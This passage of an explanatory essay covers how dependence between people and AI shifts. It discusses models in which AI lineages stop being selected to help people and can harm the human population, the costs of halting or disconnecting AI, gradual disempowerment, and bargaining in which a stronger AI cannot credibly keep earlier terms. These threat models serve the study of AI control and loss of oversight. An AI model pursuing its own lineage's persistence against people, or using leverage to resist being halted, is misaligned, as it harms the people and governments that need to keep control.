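The incentive to help also disappears surprisingly early as AI learns to repair itself. Suppose a shared failure occurs in 2 percent of AI generations, each lasting from one round of training to the next, and that helping costs 10 percent of a copy's resources. Divide the number of copies a lineage can restore alone by the number people can restore for it. When this ratio reaches

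0.02 / (0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.20

selection no longer favours any help for people, even if they always pick the right systems to restore. This 0.20 doesn't contradict Mohseni's 0.75. Lo and Zhao's ratio concerns repairs after a failure, whereas Mohseni's limit concerns everything people contribute to the AI's output.

In this model, AI lineages that depend entirely on people for repair can't drive the human population to zero. As the population shrinks, it repairs fewer lineages, each failure removes more AI, and the harm to people eases. Such AI can still harm people a lot. In one simulation, the human population declined as AI spread and recovered after AI had collapsed, and then AI began to grow again.

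Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, since nobody has good data on how often whole lineages fail. They also leave out the companies that do the repairs. A company normally restarts the model its customers pay for, which rewards AI for being useful to those customers. Whether this also rewards AI for being good for everyone else depends on how much of what is useful to customers is also good for other people.

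### How the balance changes over time

All these comparisons describe a single moment, but dependence is changing on both sides. Suppose AI use in the invented economy doubles and every loss doubles with it. A year without AI then reduces output by 5.9 percent instead of 3.0. If firms have also practised handing work back to people, and can do it in 10 days instead of 30, the loss is 5.3 percent, which offsets only a small part of the increase.

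In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists this kind of reliance among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. As AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, the most visible harms of restraining it grow, and Barnett rates this change as difficult to reverse. Public support for AI could also grow, although job losses or misuse might reduce it instead.

Barnett is mainly concerned with stopping the training of more dangerous models, which is a much smaller step than a disconnection because governments could let existing models keep running. The invented economy would then lose the improvements it had been expecting, but none of the 1,085 units it would lose in a year without AI. Growing reliance is therefore a weaker argument against a halt to training than against switching AI off, though investors who have paid for data centres on the assumption of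 steady progress would still object. A halt to training works only while the models already in use are safe enough to keep.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines dependence in the opposite direction. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and thinking. Workers can strike, and a state funded by income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers productive and reasonably content. If AI did the work and taxes on AI profits funded the state, that reason would weaken even if no AI system sought power. People would then depend more on AI run by institutions that had less need of them.

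Labour's share of American national income is evidence against expecting this soon. It has stayed around 60 percent for over a century, through many waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move into more complex work, but AI may be able to do that work too. They also expect firms and students to stop investing in skills as soon as they think AI will replace those skills. This could weaken society's fallbacks before AI has taken over the jobs.

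An expected shift in power can lead people to act before it happens. In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, people can halt the development of a more independent AI after the first period. Because a weaker AI can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, people may halt development even when continuing could have made both sides better off. In an example where the AI doesn't care about people, this happens in 65 percent of the later situations that Mohseni considers. If the AI cares about them moderately, it happens in 86 percent, because people get a better first deal and so have more to lose. The problem goes away if the AI cares about people almost as much as possible, or if it makes a binding commitment, which people would have to secure while they still had leverage.

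Rival providers and better fallbacks strengthen society's bargaining position. A customer who can move to another model can refuse a bad offer, and a firm with trained staff can refuse several providers at once. Threats can push customers to find alternatives sooner, as when the Pentagon searched for new suppliers. But rivals protect people only when a provider withdraws.

The fallbacks that use no AI could decay because AI becomes more reliable. Lo and Zhao consider people who either keep the ability to manage without AI, which puts them at a disadvantage in normal times, or rely on it completely and are helpless when it fails. In their model, selection favours a share of independent people equal to the chance of a failure divided by the size of that disadvantage. If the disadvantage is 30 percent and the chance of a failure in each human generation is 15 percent, half the population stays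 independent. If the chance drops to 3 percent, only a tenth does.

This model concerns births over many generations, so its numbers don't apply to a company, but a manager faces a similar choice. Paying for staff who can work without AI looks wasteful in every year without a serious outage. A provider that cut its downtime from 13 hours a quarter to one would improve its service, but its customers would have far fewer chances to find out whether they could still work without it.
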